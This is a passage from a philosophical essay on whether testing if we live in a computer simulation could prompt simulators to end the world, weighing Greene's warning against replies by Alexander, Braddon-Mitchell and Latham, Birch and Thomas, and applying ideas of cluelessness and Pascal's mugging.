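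The answer would change more if simulators rescued the people in a finished run. Greene's figure of −1 assumes that termination means death, but simulators might move those people to a pleasant life elsewhere. Greene replies that moral beliefs vary so widely even today that we cannot predict what posthumans would feel obliged to do. Turchin and colleagues propose that we permit simulations of past minds only if those minds continue somewhere after the run ends. They concede that long afterlives for so many people would take a lot of resources, but expect them to take less than unchecked nesting, partly because the simulators could run them slowly.

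This proposal uses Greene's reasoning to reach a different conclusion. If Margaret rewrites her program so that each copy who runs it wakes up in a life as good as the one she left, she has reason to think the original Margaret wrote it that way too. The −1 becomes 0, and running the program has a slightly positive expected value under both theories. As before, this depends on the simulators thinking as she does.

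Greene also answers the objection that his argument would rule out too many other activities. Technology, population growth and the exploration of other planets all add to the computation needed to simulate humanity, yet nobody thinks we should stop them for the simulators' sake. He replies that these require a bounded amount of computation, which simulators could in principle predict. He argues that even a giant computer that proves theorems or simulates billions of people in euphoria would require a limited amount, while ancestor simulations can multiply without end unless somebody restricts them.

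The difference is less sharp than Greene suggests. If the simulators represent a computer down to its logic elements, as Bostrom supposed, a machine of a given size and speed takes about the same computing power to simulate whatever program it runs. Any worlds simulated on it have to share its existing capacity. The computing power needed grows without limit only if people keep building more computers, or if the simulators insist that the simulated machine do everything their own does. An accurate history of the simulators' own civilization might require the latter, so Greene's distinction holds best for simulators who want to study the period when they began running simulations.

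### Finding simulations inside the world

Bostrom wrote that creating ancestor simulations would give us strong evidence that civilizations do survive and choose to run them, so we would have to conclude that we are simulated ourselves. We would also have to suspect that our simulators are simulated. Greene relies on the first conclusion when he says that anyone about to run ancestor simulations should assume they will be nested inside another simulation.

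Torres (2014), in *Why Running Simulations May Mean the End is Near*, draws a darker conclusion from the same reasoning. If our simulators are probably simulated, and theirs are too, there may be many levels of worlds above us, and the end of any one would end all those below it. Nobody would have to shut a simulation down deliberately, since a war five levels up might destroy the building that houses the computer. If, for illustration, each level had an independent 1 per cent chance of failing in a given period, a world with ten levels above it would face a risk of almost 10 per cent. Torres adds that lower levels contain more simulated worlds, so we are probably near the bottom, where the risk is greatest.

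Turchin and colleagues suggest that time might run faster at each level down, which would reduce this danger. If each simulation ran a thousand times faster than the world outside it, a century at level 2 would take less than an hour in base reality, leaving little time for an accident there. But the computer in base reality would also have to supply the extra speed.

Thomas rejects the assumption that finding simulations inside our own world must make it more likely that we are simulated. His main point, which he credits to Lewis's *The Doomsday Argument and the Simulation Argument* (2013), is that most simulated worlds probably contain few simulations of their own, so a world with many is unusual among simulated worlds.

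In Thomas's example, people in base reality run 100 simulated worlds, the people in each of those run another 100, and the process stops there. Of the resulting 10,101 worlds, 10,100 are simulated. If every world has the same population, someone who knows only this should put the odds that she is simulated at 10,100 to 1. Now suppose she learns that her own world contains simulations. This rules out the 10,000 worlds at the second level, which contain none, and leaves base reality and the 100 worlds at the first level, so the odds fall to 100 to 1. The discovery is strong evidence that she is in base reality, although she should still be about 99 per cent sure that she is simulated.

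Before the discovery, she should have thought she was probably at level 2, but she should now think she is probably at level 1, with only base reality above her. A world that contains simulations cannot be in the bottom layer, although Torres's argument puts a civilization that runs simulations near the bottom of the stack.

The woman in the example knew from the start how many simulations there were. Suppose instead that she doubted whether anybody runs simulations, and gave equal credence to Thomas's arrangement and to a single unsimulated world where nobody ever runs one. The odds that she is simulated would then be about even. If she found simulations in her world, only Thomas's arrangement would be left, and the odds would rise to 100 to 1. Bostrom describes this effect, and Thomas does not deny that it can happen, but he claims that the discovery need not raise the odds.

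Thomas adds that a person who finds a secret laboratory full of busy computers knows only that simulations appear to be running, because she cannot see inside the machines. This appearance would strongly support the view that she is simulated only if it were much more likely in a simulated world than in base reality, and he sees no reason to think that it is.

His reply has little effect on Margaret's case, because Greene set it up so that many of her copies face the same choice as the original. It matters more for a real civilization, since few simulated people may ever become able to run simulations. Turchin and colleagues describe a chain in which people in the 23rd century simulate the 22nd, and those simulated people simulate the 21st. If each world runs thousands of simulations, there are millions of 21st-century worlds whose inhabitants cannot yet simulate anybody. People who could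 run ancestor simulations would then have better reason than we do to think they are in base reality. If they feared a rule like Margaret's, they could confirm that it didn't apply to them only by running a simulation and surviving.

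## The case that testing is safe

Scott Alexander, the blogger who replied to Greene's newspaper article, thinks testing whether we are simulated would do no harm because the simulators would be ready for it. He takes the danger of overloading their computer more seriously, but would leave that problem to the superintelligent AIs he expects to be advising us by the time it arises. The philosophers David Braddon-Mitchell and Andrew Latham (2024), in *Ancestor Simulations and the Dangers of Simulation Probes*, go further and argue that a test would be safe even if it succeeded.

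### Simulators who expect a test

Alexander argues that simulators would see a test coming and fake its result. He reasons that anyone who can simulate billions of conscious beings must have almost free labor, so the simulators could have something watch our world all the time. He adds that if they run thousands or millions of worlds, physicists in earlier ones must also have thought of checking the cosmic background radiation, the faint glow left over from the early universe, for signs of a simulation. If such tests had kept ending worlds, the simulators would have fixed the flaw.

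This depends on the order in which the worlds run. If the simulators run 1,000 worlds, find the flaw and fix it before they run another 999,000, only one world in a thousand has it. But Greene expects researchers to want many runs at once, and if all million start together, they all still have the flaw when their physicists start testing. One of Alexander's readers suggested that the simulators had already restored a backup after such an experiment, then arranged for the *New York Times* to publish Greene's warning to prevent a repeat. This is hard to take seriously, but a newspaper article would alter history much less than new laws of physics would.

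Alexander also argues that an accurate simulation of a scientific civilization has to include its speculation about being simulated. The simulators have probably wondered about it themselves, and he thinks panicking over it would be as odd as panicking when simulated people invent science or religion. Turchin and colleagues likewise suspect that nobody could simulate the 21st century without including some scientists who think they may be simulated. They note that people had discussed the simulation argument for about 20 years without the world ending, which suggests that any simulators tolerate the discussion. They consider this weak evidence, because if the simulators had ended a world over it, nobody there would be left to notice.

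Greene can accept nearly all of this, since his warning is about positive results, not speculation. Alexander's only reply to that warning is that the simulators would fix or fake the result beforehand. If he is right, the test is harmless but tells us almost nothing, since we would get a negative result whether or not we were simulated. Anyone who wants a test that could succeed needs another reason to think success would be safe.

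### Simulators who may be simulated themselves

Braddon-Mitchell and Latham offer several such reasons in a chain of "even if" arguments, each meant for readers who reject the ones before it. They claim that a test could endanger a simulated world only if all of these arguments fail. Greene does not appear to have answered them in print, and *The Simulation Argument*, Bostrom's online bibliography of the debate, lists no reply.

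They begin by questioning the assumption that our simulators would care only about what can happen in base reality. The simulation hypothesis is plausible only if civilizations are very likely to develop simulations, and in that case there are probably several layers of them. Our simulators might then be simulated too. Let n be the number of layers, including base reality. With two layers, the simulators of any simulated world must be in base reality. With three, we could be in either of two simulated layers, and our simulators are in base reality only if we are in the upper one. If we are equally likely to be in any simulated layer, the chance that our simulators are in base reality is

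P = 1 / (n − 1)

This is one half for three layers, one third for four and one tenth for eleven.

The formula gives every layer the same weight, although the deeper layers probably contain far more people. If every world has the same population and runs b simulations, down to the last layer, the chance is

P = 1 / (1 + b + b² + … + b^(n−2))

With three layers and 100 simulations per world, it is one in 101 instead of one half. *The Simulation Argument Reconsidered* considers the objection that we have apparently seen no glitches, whereas deeply nested worlds should have more of them because they can inherit faults from the worlds above them and are more likely to run short of computing power. The paper replies that deeply nested worlds may be so numerous that they still make up most of the glitch-free worlds.

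Simulators who knew or suspected that they were themselves simulated might be very interested in what happens when a society discovers that it is in a simulation. Braddon-Mitchell and Latham suggest that such simulators might even end worlds that seemed unlikely to make the discovery, and think that this argument, if right, almost settles the matter.

It settles less than that, because Greene's argument still works in two cases. If simulators forbid nested simulations, as Greene thinks they have reason to, there are only two layers and our simulators are in base reality. The argument also works if our simulators are simulated but have never found evidence of it. If we found such evidence, our history would then differ from theirs, just as it would if they were historians in base reality.

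Braddon-Mitchell and Latham also claim only that simulators are as likely to be interested in simulated worlds as in unsimulated ones. In the invented figures used earlier, the chance that simulators would respond to a discovery by ending the world was one in 40, and the test was worth running only if that chance was below one in a million. If interest in the discovery stops half of the simulators who would otherwise have ended the world, the chance falls to one in 80, which is still 12,500 times that limit.

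### What people would do with the news

Even if the simulators care only about base reality, a discovery harms their research only if it changes how people behave, and Braddon-Mitchell and Latham expect it to change very little. They rely on Chalmers's view, which Greene shares, that the tables and trees in a simulated world are real. People who learned that a computer runs the world would still have to deal with wars, pandemics and climate change. A climate scientist would have no new reason to study simulators instead, and a young person who wanted to be a social worker would still want to be one. At most, they think, some fundamental physicists would change subject. Even physics could carry on much as before, because researchers working on faster-than-light travel would still need the physics of their own world.

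A referee suggested to them that people might stop feeling in control of their decisions if they learned that someone had made their world. They reply that many people, perhaps most, already believe in a creator, and that in some religions this belief is central to how people understand their freedom. They concede that it is hard to separate the effects of believing in a creator from those of a religion's customs and history. One of them also has early data suggesting that people's sense of free will changes very little when they consider the possibility that other agents control the world, though both authors put little weight on it.

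Wen (2025), in *Simulation & Manipulation*, argues that if we take the possibility of being simulated seriously enough, we should conclude that manipulation very likely does not undermine moral responsibility. If so, people who discovered they were simulated would have a reason to keep holding each other responsible. They might stop anyway, and Braddon-Mitchell and Latham admit that beliefs often affect people without giving them good reasons.

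The comparison with religion may support Greene's position more than theirs. Beliefs about what a creator wants have started wars, founded states and determined what hundreds of millions of people eat. A simulation of European history without Christianity would probably not produce the same politics. Existing religions do not spoil the simulators' data, because the simulators' ancestors presumably had them too. But a new belief in creators, backed by a measurement that any government could repeat, would alter the history the simulators wanted to study.

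People would also have practical reasons to act on the news. They might try to contact or please the simulators. *Business models for the simulation hypothesis* (2024), which looks at simulated worlds from their operators' point of view, mentions that people who know they are simulated may try to escape. Politicians might campaign on rival theories of what the simulators want. Chalmers's view may reassure people that their houses are real, but it doesn't address whether the program will still be running next year, which might matter to people saving for retirement.

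Braddon-Mitchell and Latham assume that the simulators do not intervene in people's lives, because interfering would make the simulation useless. But Bostrom suggested that simulators might edit people's memories to hide a flaw, so a physicist who had just found one would have reason to wonder about her memory.

However, Greene's argument requires a discovery to change more than a few careers. Researchers who compare trends across a million runs can ignore small random disturbances, because these average out. A discovery would spoil their results only if it pushed history in a consistent direction, for instance by drawing talent and money into research on the simulators in every world where it occurred. *The Simulation Argument Reconsidered* also claims, in a footnote and without argument, that evidence of being simulated would change people's behavior and make the simulation less valuable.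 The discovery might set off something like a religious revolution, or it might be like the discovery of the Higgs boson, which most non-physicists soon stopped thinking about.

### Mistaken discoveries

Braddon-Mitchell and Latham argue that even if the news that we live in a simulation would transform history, the same change could happen in base reality, because physicists there could report that result by mistake. They distinguish three ways a test can succeed. A cosmic-ray detector, for example, might have a needle that stays at zero in base reality but swings to the right if simulated space has a grid.

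The test is causally successful if it has an outcome that it would not have had in base reality. This could happen without anyone noticing, for example if the grid disturbs the rays as expected but the needle is jammed. The test is apparently successful if everything people can see is as it would be after a real discovery, with the needle swinging and the laboratory announcing the result. A loose wire could cause this even in base reality. The test is fully successful if it is both causally and apparently successful, and the physicists also know that the needle moved and that it would have stayed at zero in base reality.

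A test that only appears to succeed doesn't give anyone knowledge that the world is simulated, but it should affect voters and students choosing a career in the same way as a real success, because they respond to what they believe. Braddon-Mitchell and Latham imagine two laboratories in base reality. Lab A tests whether its world is simulated. Lab B is fairly sure that the world is not simulated, but wants to know what would happen if Lab A announced convincing evidence that it was. Lab B can find out by watching a simulated copy of Lab A. If the copy's announcement rests on a mistake, Lab B gets its answer directly. If the copy makes a real discovery, the effects on society should be much the same, and Lab B also learns what to expect if its own world turns out to be simulated.

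They add that every historical "what if" has to begin with a small miracle. To study a world in which the Archduke survives, simulators have to cause an event that did not happen in their own past. A needle that swings because of the simulation's grid could also start such a history, and simulators might want to see where it leads.

This shows that a discovery could be useful to somebody, but our simulators might be working on something else. Lab B might be glad to have a recording of the discovery, but the discovery would still spoil the run for researchers studying the effects of a world war.

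A mistake in base reality would also have a different history from a real discovery. Other laboratories would repeat the experiment and get zero, someone would find the fault, such as a loose wire, and the mistake would probably be corrected within a few years. In a simulated world with a grid, every laboratory that built a good enough detector would confirm the result. Braddon-Mitchell and Latham rely on logical possibilities of the kind in which every detector in base reality fails in the same way for a century. Such an unlikely case is of little use to historians who want to know how things would probably have gone. Greene needs to claim only that people in base reality would not keep observing a positive result. His claim that nobody there would observe one is too strong, since their instruments can mislead them.

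### Tests that crash the program

Braddon-Mitchell and Latham consider whether a successful probe could end the world without affecting anyone's beliefs, by pushing the simulation into a state its programmers had not planned for. The universe might turn to gas or ooze, or the software might shut down. They know of no persuasive reason to expect this. It would take terrible programming, and a badly programmed world could fail in all sorts of circumstances. They think programmers would, if anything, have taken extra care over an event as interesting as a simulation probe.

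They give the same reply to the suggestion that a probe might change the simulation's laws. They also doubt that the tiny physical disturbance in the detector could change the course of history by itself. That would be a serious worry only if history constantly depended on when individual particles decay.

Bad programming probably threatens every simulated world, and *Business models for the simulation hypothesis* notes that all software has defects. But that doesn't mean all activities are equally risky. Programmers tend to find bugs in common situations early, because those situations keep coming up, so the bugs that remain are mostly in rare ones. An experiment designed to find where a simulation's approximations break down is a deliberate search for a rare situation.

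High-energy cosmic rays strike the atmosphere whether or not anyone measures them, so a simulation that could not handle them would presumably have failed long ago. But if the simulators fill in detail only when somebody looks, as Bostrom supposed, a new kind of detector may require the simulation to produce detail it has never produced before.

Turchin and colleagues think that attentive simulators who had run a world many times would have removed most of its bugs. They expect bugs to accumulate in abandoned simulations, which keep running after their makers have lost interest. If so, a world is unlikely to be at risk of both a crash and a deliberate shutdown. Simulators who watch closely might end a world because of a discovery, but they would probably have fixed its bugs. In an abandoned simulation, nobody would notice the discovery, but nobody would restart the program if it crashed either.

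Turchin and colleagues also list ten possible causes of termination, roughly from most to least likely. Overload ranks first, glitches and viruses rank fourth, and people's awareness that they are in a simulation ranks fifth. They consider an observed glitch a much less likely cause than overload, because simulators could remove glitches in advance or rewind the world and correct them.

### Whether caution forbids the test or requires it

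A reader who finds all four arguments fairly convincing could still think the test too dangerous. Suppose she is 90 per cent sure of each one, treats them as independent, and thinks that if all four failed, the simulators would end the world one time in ten. The chance that they would end it after a discovery is then

t = 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1/100,000

This is ten times the limit of one in a million. If she is 95 per cent sure of each argument instead, the chance falls to about one in 1.6 million and the test becomes worth running. But the arguments are not independent. Two of them rely on simulators being curious about what a discovery does to a society, and both fail if the simulators are not.

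Braddon-Mitchell and Latham do not assign such numbers, but they think the remaining possibility of disaster is so remote that only a strong precautionary principle could make it a reason not to test. Such a principle forbids any act that might lead to catastrophe, however improbable. But simulators might also end worlds that never test, perhaps because they want to learn from the result. The principle therefore forbids both testing and not testing, so it cannot guide the choice. They conclude that if anyone develops a simulation probe, we should use it.

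This is a good objection to the principle, but Greene's argument does not depend on that principle. His scientific-conduct premise allows experiments whose chance of destroying us is exceedingly small. He makes a similar point in explaining why his argument differs from Pascal's Wager, the argument that we should bet on God because the reward would be infinite. A traditional objection to the Wager is that another god might offer an infinite reward for different behavior. When the rewards are infinite, even a very improbable rival god is a problem for the argument. The losses Greene considers are finite, so a possible danger on the other side cancels the danger he describes only if it is about as probable and about as bad.

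Testing is the safer choice if the simulators are likely enough to end a world for failing to test. How likely they must be depends on whether any test would satisfy them or only a discovery. Suppose, as before, that the test has one chance in a thousand of exposing a simulation, and that the simulators then have one chance in 40 of ending the world. If we are simulated, the test has one chance in 40,000 of ending our world by exposing the simulation. If any test would satisfy the simulators, testing is safer when the chance that they would end a world for failing to test is above one in 40,000. If they insist on a discovery, that chance must be above one in 40, because the test would satisfy them only in the one case in a thousand where it succeeds.

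Greene has at least some reason to think that simulators might end worlds that make a discovery, since researchers today throw away spoiled runs. Simulators might instead end worlds that never test, because they may be curious about discovery. But if they want to know what a discovery does to a society, they need some worlds without one for comparison, so they would have reason to let those worlds run. They might also be patient. Unless they have set a deadline, a civilization can put off the test for a century and still run it.

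## The case that nobody can estimate the risk

A simulator might end a world for making a discovery, or for failing to look. We can compare these two kinds of simulator only if we know something about how likely each is. All our evidence about what advanced civilizations could build, or might want, comes from our own world. If that world is simulated, its makers decided what we would find in it. The philosopher Jonathan Birch thinks a problem of this kind defeats Bostrom's argument before the question of risk arises.

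### Trusting and distrusting the same evidence

In *On the 'Simulation Argument' and Selective Scepticism*, Birch (2012) points out that Bostrom relies on scientific evidence at one step and sets it aside at another. Bostrom cites what physicists know about the limits of computation to show that posthumans could run vast numbers of ancestor simulations. But he has to assume that you have no evidence about whether you are simulated to show that your credence in being simulated should equal the fraction of people who are. The comparison with junk DNA depends on the same assumption, because the percentage of carriers settles your credence only if nothing else you know bears on whether you are one. If carriers usually had red hair, your own hair colour would also be evidence.

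Bostrom's argument therefore requires us to have good evidence about planet-sized computers that nobody has built, but no evidence that our hands are physically real. Birch calls this selective scepticism, and he thinks we know at least as much about our hands as about the ultimate limits of computation. If we trust our evidence, we can trust it about our hands, and the principle of indifference no longer applies. If we distrust it, we lose our reason to think anybody could run so many simulations.

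This objection seems easy to answer. Either our evidence about computers is reliable and Bostrom's argument works, or the evidence is unreliable because we are simulated. Turchin and colleagues make this reply to a similar objection by Danila Medvedev, using an example in which an apparently omniscient alien tells you that you are dreaming. If the alien is real, it is telling the truth, and if it is not, you are dreaming about it. Either way you are dreaming, even though nobody should trust what they hear in a dream.

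Our own case is harder because accurate physics gives us at most a percentage, whereas a truthful alien would settle the question. Birch changes the DNA example to show why this matters. Suppose you are told that 60 per cent of people carry the sequence, and you also learn that only non-carriers reliably hear the true figure. If you are a carrier, the real figure could be anything. Birch sees no reason why your credence that you carry the sequence must now be at least 60 per cent. You have no reason to believe the figure unless you already have grounds for thinking you are a non-carrier. Such grounds would themselves be evidence about you, so the percentage alone would no longer settle your credence. Birch defended this answer in *Paper on the simulation argument and selective scepticism*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, where he argued that if we assume our evidence is accurate, we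 are much less likely to be simulated.

Another possible repair is to say that our computers at least set a lower bound on the power of real ones, because a real machine must be as powerful as any machine it simulates. But planet-sized computers exist in our world only as calculations. Birch replies that simulators could make someone believe in such machines just by simulating one observer's experiences. Perhaps posthumans enjoy creating people whose apparent laws of physics are far more permissive than the real ones, and need a computer the size of a galaxy to simulate one person. A simulated person could safely infer only that at least one civilization could run at least one simulation.

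Greene answers Birch with Chalmers's view that the objects in a simulated world are real. If that is right, we have real human hands whether or not a computer runs the world, so we can take the simulation hypothesis seriously without doubting that we have hands. This answer is incomplete, because Chalmers's view makes most of our beliefs about our own surroundings true but implies nothing about the laws of physics in the simulators' world, which determine how many simulations anyone can run there.

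It implies nothing about the simulators' motives either. Turchin and colleagues do not think Medvedev's objection refutes the simulation argument, but they concede that it casts doubt on our guesses about the simulators' computers and ethics, and about whether our own descendants are simulating us.

### The expected ratio

Thomas agrees that if we are simulated, we cannot have much evidence about how many people live in base reality. He therefore uses the evidence about computers only on the assumption that we are not simulated, in which case it is reliable. The usual argument also requires confidence that simulated people greatly outnumber unsimulated ones, which Bostrom himself gives only about a one-in-three chance. Thomas shows that the expected ratio of simulated to unsimulated people only has to be high, which is possible even if the actual ratio is probably zero.

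He counts only people who live on minor variants of 21st-century Earth. Suppose you think that, if you are not simulated, there is a 0.9 chance that nobody ever simulates such people and a 0.1 chance that there are 100 simulated ones for every unsimulated one. The expected ratio, on the assumption that you are not simulated, is

0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 100 = 10

Thomas proves that the odds that you are simulated must be at least as high as this number. His example shows why. Give 9 units of probability to the possibility that nobody runs simulations and you are unsimulated. The possibility that people do run them and you are unsimulated then gets 1 unit, because you thought it one-ninth as likely. But if people do run them, there are 100 simulated people for every unsimulated one, so the possibility that you are one of the simulated people gets 100 units. The odds are

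100 / (9 + 1) = 10

You should therefore be at least 91 per cent sure that you are simulated, even though you think an unsimulated civilization like ours would probably never simulate anybody. The odds could be higher than 10 to 1 because the example may not count every way of being simulated.

Thomas presents this as a response to Birch and to Crawford, who raised a related objection in *Freak Observers and the Simulation Argument* (2013). Crawford also argued that reasoning of the same form would show that we are freak observers, minds formed by chance in a random fluctuation. Thomas sets that possibility aside by not counting such minds as people. He thinks his version also avoids Brueckner's simpler objection that nobody can assign a probability to a high ratio.

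However, the calculation works only if you have no other strong evidence about whether you are simulated, and part of Birch's objection applies again here. Astronomers say that the universe is more than 10 billion years old and mostly lifeless. Simulators could save effort by simulating a small inhabited region and making the rest look real, so if you know that the universe really is vast and mostly lifeless, you have evidence that you are not simulated. Thomas suggests that you may know only that it looks that way, because the reasoning above already makes it unlikely that the appearance is accurate. He admits that he has no compelling argument for this reply but thinks it is defensible.

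Thomas's result is of limited help to a laboratory deciding whether to run a test. In the earlier example, the credence that the world is simulated was one third, and the expected loss from the test was about eight times the value of the discovery. Raising the credence to 10/11 raises the loss to about 23 times that value. Whether the test does more harm than good still depends on how the simulators would react. The expected ratio gives no information about that, because every simulated person on a 21st-century Earth counts equally in it, whether her simulators would end her world for making a discovery, reward her for it or never notice.

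The calculation does offer one basis for an estimate. Those 100 units belong to a world that we would expect to find if we were not simulated, so its simulators are like the descendants we expect to have. If we could predict that our descendants would end one in ten of the simulations whose inhabitants discovered the truth, we could apply that figure to ourselves for those 100 units. Greene does something similar when he extrapolates from how researchers treat spoiled runs today. But the words "at least" allow for simulators who are nothing like our descendants, and the calculation sets no limit on how likely those are. One participant in the LessWrong discussion argued that if our simulators are incomprehensible aliens, we can't speculate about their motives.

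### Simulators who want the opposite

If we speculate about simulators' motives, we can imagine one who ends worlds that test whether they are simulated, but we can just as easily imagine one who ends worlds that do not. Hanson's advice to be entertaining suggests a motive for the second, since a civilization that had just discovered its simulators might be the most entertaining one they had.

Turchin and colleagues suggest that simulators may end a world when it passes some threshold unknown to its inhabitants, such as creating genetically engineered babies, traveling to the stars, or destroying life on Mars, which the simulators might take as a sign of hostility. A civilization that tried to avoid every possible trigger could hardly do anything, and it could not be sure that doing nothing was safe.

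We can still infer a little about the simulators from the world they run. Turchin and colleagues argue that simulators who cared greatly about our welfare would not create a world in which children die of cancer, unless they switched off people's experiences during the worst pain. They conclude that our simulators, if they exist, are probably more or less indifferent to human suffering, which makes them less likely to rescue us when the simulation ends. This conclusion does not help much in estimating the risk of the test, because indifferent simulators might end a world that had spoiled their data, or might not care enough to look.

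The difficulty becomes clear when we put the opposed possibilities into the earlier calculation. Let a be the chance that the simulators would end the world if we discovered that it was simulated, and b the chance that they would end it if we did not. If losing the world is L times as bad as the discovery is good, the discovery is worth making only if

a − b < 1 / L

If L is a million, we need to know the difference between the two chances, a and b, to within one in a million. Suppose we knew only that each was between one in 10,000 and one in 100. The difference could then be almost one in 100 in either direction, which is about 10,000 times the margin we need. If a and b were exactly equal, the dangers would cancel and the knowledge would make the test worthwhile, but we would need a reason to think they were equal.

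Greene reports that people most often respond to his argument by comparing it to Pascal's Wager. He accepts that both arguments appeal to what a creator might do in response to our choices, but thinks the usual objections to the Wager do not apply to his. One objection is that somebody could give God's existence a probability of zero. A person who was equally certain that the world is not simulated would have no interest in testing it, so Greene does not need to persuade her. Other objections depend on the Wager's infinite reward, which Greene's argument does not need. They include Diderot's objection about rival gods, mentioned earlier, and William James's suggestion that God may not reward people who believe for the sake of a bet.

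Greene adds that if Pascal had proposed a specific hypothesis about God that he thought probable, and had given the outcomes finite values, people could have disputed his probabilities and values but not objected in principle. He says the same is true of his own argument, because it concerns a specific possibility, a simulation programmed to end when certain things happen, and a loss that is great but finite.

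Because the values are finite, a far-fetched rival cannot cancel Greene's warning merely by being possible. But we still have to weigh the rivals against it, and the values being finite doesn't show how much weight each one deserves. The specificity of Greene's hypothesis doesn't help either, because adding detail cannot make a hypothesis more probable, and we can describe simulators who end worlds whose inhabitants never look in just as much detail. Greene needs evidence that favors his hypothesis over the opposite one, and he has some, because researchers do throw away spoiled data. This evidence makes his argument better than Pascal's, but it doesn't establish whether the difference between a and b is one in 100 or one in a billion.

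### When unknowns cancel and when they do not

Philosophers call it cluelessness when we have no adequate ground for judging which of two acts will turn out better. James Lenman thought this was a serious problem for anyone who judges acts by their consequences, since most consequences of any act are unpredictable. If a physicist stops to tie her shoelace, she may delay a stranger, who then meets a different partner and has different children, and the rest of history may change.

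In *Cluelessness*, Greaves (2016) argues that Lenman's cases are less troubling than they look. We have no reason to think that tying the shoelace is more likely to lead to a distant war than leaving it untied. The unknown effects are equally likely to favor either choice, so we can ignore them and decide based on the effects we can foresee. Greaves calls this simple cluelessness. She thinks the real problem is complex cluelessness, which arises when we have definite reasons to expect that an act will do good in some ways and harm in others, but no clear way to weigh those reasons.

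Some dangers of a simulation test are of the simple kind. Simulators might end worlds whose physicists run experiments on a Tuesday, or worlds whose physicists don't, and we can ignore both possibilities. But Greene gives a reason for simulators to end a world whose inhabitants make a discovery, and Braddon-Mitchell and Latham give a reason for simulators to want that discovery made. These reasons differ in kind, and we cannot assume they are equally strong just because we don't know which is stronger.

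The boundary between simple and complex cluelessness is not sharp, because people can invent a reason for almost anything. The idea that simulators would end a world for creating genetically engineered babies sounds arbitrary until somebody suggests that engineered people would no longer resemble the ancestors the simulators wanted to study. Someone who thought hard enough could turn most simple cluelessness into complex cluelessness without learning anything about the simulators.

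One way to represent this sort of ignorance is with an imprecise credence, which is a range instead of a single number. Somebody might say only that the chance of simulators ending the world after a discovery is between one in 10 billion and one in 40. If we ignore simulators who want a discovery, the test is worth running when that chance is below one in a million. The range therefore includes values that favor running the test and values that favor not running it.

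On a common rule, an act is permissible unless some alternative is better at every probability in the range. The laboratory may then run the test or not. This doesn't make the two options equally good, because any small advantage would decide between equally good options. If the physicists found that the discovery would be twice as valuable as they had thought, the limit would rise to one in 500,000. That is still well inside the range, so the rule would still permit either choice. The rule settles the choice only if the whole range lies on one side of the limit.

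A more cautious rule is to choose the option whose worst expected outcome is least bad. If the only danger is from simulators who dislike discoveries, the rule is against running the test. But simulators might instead end the world for lack of a discovery. If the probability of that has the same range, the worst case is equally bad either way, and the rule narrowly favors testing because of what we might learn. The rule gives a definite answer, but that answer depends on which motives we consider.

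In *Simplifying cluelessness*, Trammell (2019) doubts that imprecise credences explain cluelessness well. He describes cluelessness as having no idea at all what to do, and distinguishes it from choosing between acts whose results merely vary widely. He thinks it isn't obvious what "having some idea what to do" means for a person with imprecise credences.

A commenter in the Effective Altruism Forum discussion *Andreas Mogensen's Maximal Cluelessness* argues that there are strong reasons for credences to be sharp, meaning single numbers rather than ranges. The commenter thinks that even someone who can only set very wide bounds will surely have different average estimates for different problems, and adds that similar arguments for complex cluelessness would apply to decisions about our own self-interest.

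A laboratory that used sharp credences would be cautious more often than one might expect. Suppose a physicist is 90 per cent sure that the chance of simulators ending the world after a discovery is one in 10 billion, but leaves a 10 per cent chance that it is one in a thousand. The average is about one in 10,000, a hundred times the limit. Almost all of that average comes from the small chance of a serious danger, so she cannot approve the test just because she is nearly certain that the danger is negligible. She would also have to average the opposite danger in the same way and find it nearly as large.

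### Small chances of vast losses

Letting a 10 per cent doubt outweigh a 90 per cent conviction is not obviously mistaken, and engineers reason like this about dams. But the method becomes harder to accept as the probabilities shrink and the stakes grow. In Bostrom's short 2009 dialogue "Pascal's Mugging", an unarmed mugger asks Pascal to hand over his wallet in return for an enormous reward the next day. Pascal is almost certain that the man is lying, but however small a probability Pascal gives to the promise, the mugger can name a reward large enough to make the exchange look worthwhile.

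The rewards in this story are finite, so Greene's reply about Pascal's Wager does not apply to it. His argument still differs from the mugger's, because the mugger can raise his offer whenever Pascal's credence falls, while Greene is concerned with the loss of one world. If L is a million and the chance that simulators would end the world after a discovery falls to one in a billion, Greene cannot raise the stakes to compensate, and the test should go ahead.

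The loss is fixed, however, only if we agree on what to count. Someone who includes every future generation might say that losing the world would be a trillion times as bad as the discovery is good. The highest acceptable risk would then fall to one in a trillion, and nobody could hope to show that the risk from simulators was that low. The argument would then be much more like Pascal's mugging.

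Turchin and colleagues expect, for other reasons, that most of the likelier kinds of simulation will end within hundreds of years at most, whatever the inhabitants do. If they are right, and a simulated world ended early, its people would probably lose a few centuries at most. An unsimulated world might have billions of years ahead of it, but simulators could not end it. The largest estimates of the loss assume such a long future, so they probably overstate what people in a simulated world could lose.

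Philosophers call a theory of choice fanatical if it always prefers a sufficiently large prize to a modest certain good, no matter how small the chance of winning. Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas have shown that a theory that avoids fanaticism must either sometimes turn down an enormous potential gain to prevent a tiny increase in risk, or allow A to be better than B and B better than C without A being better than C. Hayden Wilkinson has defended fanaticism by arguing that the alternatives are worse. Others, such as Bradley Monton, think that we should ignore probabilities below some threshold.

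Greene's scientific-conduct premise already includes something like a threshold, because it permits experiments whose chance of destroying us is exceedingly small. This protects him from the charge of fanaticism, but he still faces the usual problem that risks below a threshold can add up to one above it. Suppose laboratories ignore any risk below one in a million, and each test carries the one-in-three-million risk used as an illustration earlier. Every laboratory may then go ahead. But if a hundred of them run independent tests, the combined risk is about one in 30,000, far above the threshold. The verdict depends on whether we assess the tests one by one or together, even though the grouping presumably doesn't affect how the simulators respond.

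The mugging also bears on Thomas's argument for being simulated. Because he uses an expected ratio, a tiny chance of an astronomical number of simulations can determine the result. If you give one chance in a billion to a ratio of a trillion to one, the expected ratio is at least 1,000. This calculation doesn't weigh the value of outcomes, so it is not fanatical in the philosophers' sense, but a reader who distrusts multiplying tiny probabilities by huge numbers in the mugging may hesitate here too.

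### Whether survival is evidence

If we cannot work out from general principles what simulators would do, perhaps we can learn it from experience. Suppose that we are simulated, and consider two hypotheses, that the simulators end half of the worlds that run a certain kind of test, and that they end none. We start by giving each a credence of one half. Then we run the test, and the world goes on. Our credence that the simulators end half of such worlds should fall to

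(0.5 × 0.5) / (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1) = 1/3

If we survive ten such tests, and the simulators decide separately each time, it falls to one in 1,025.

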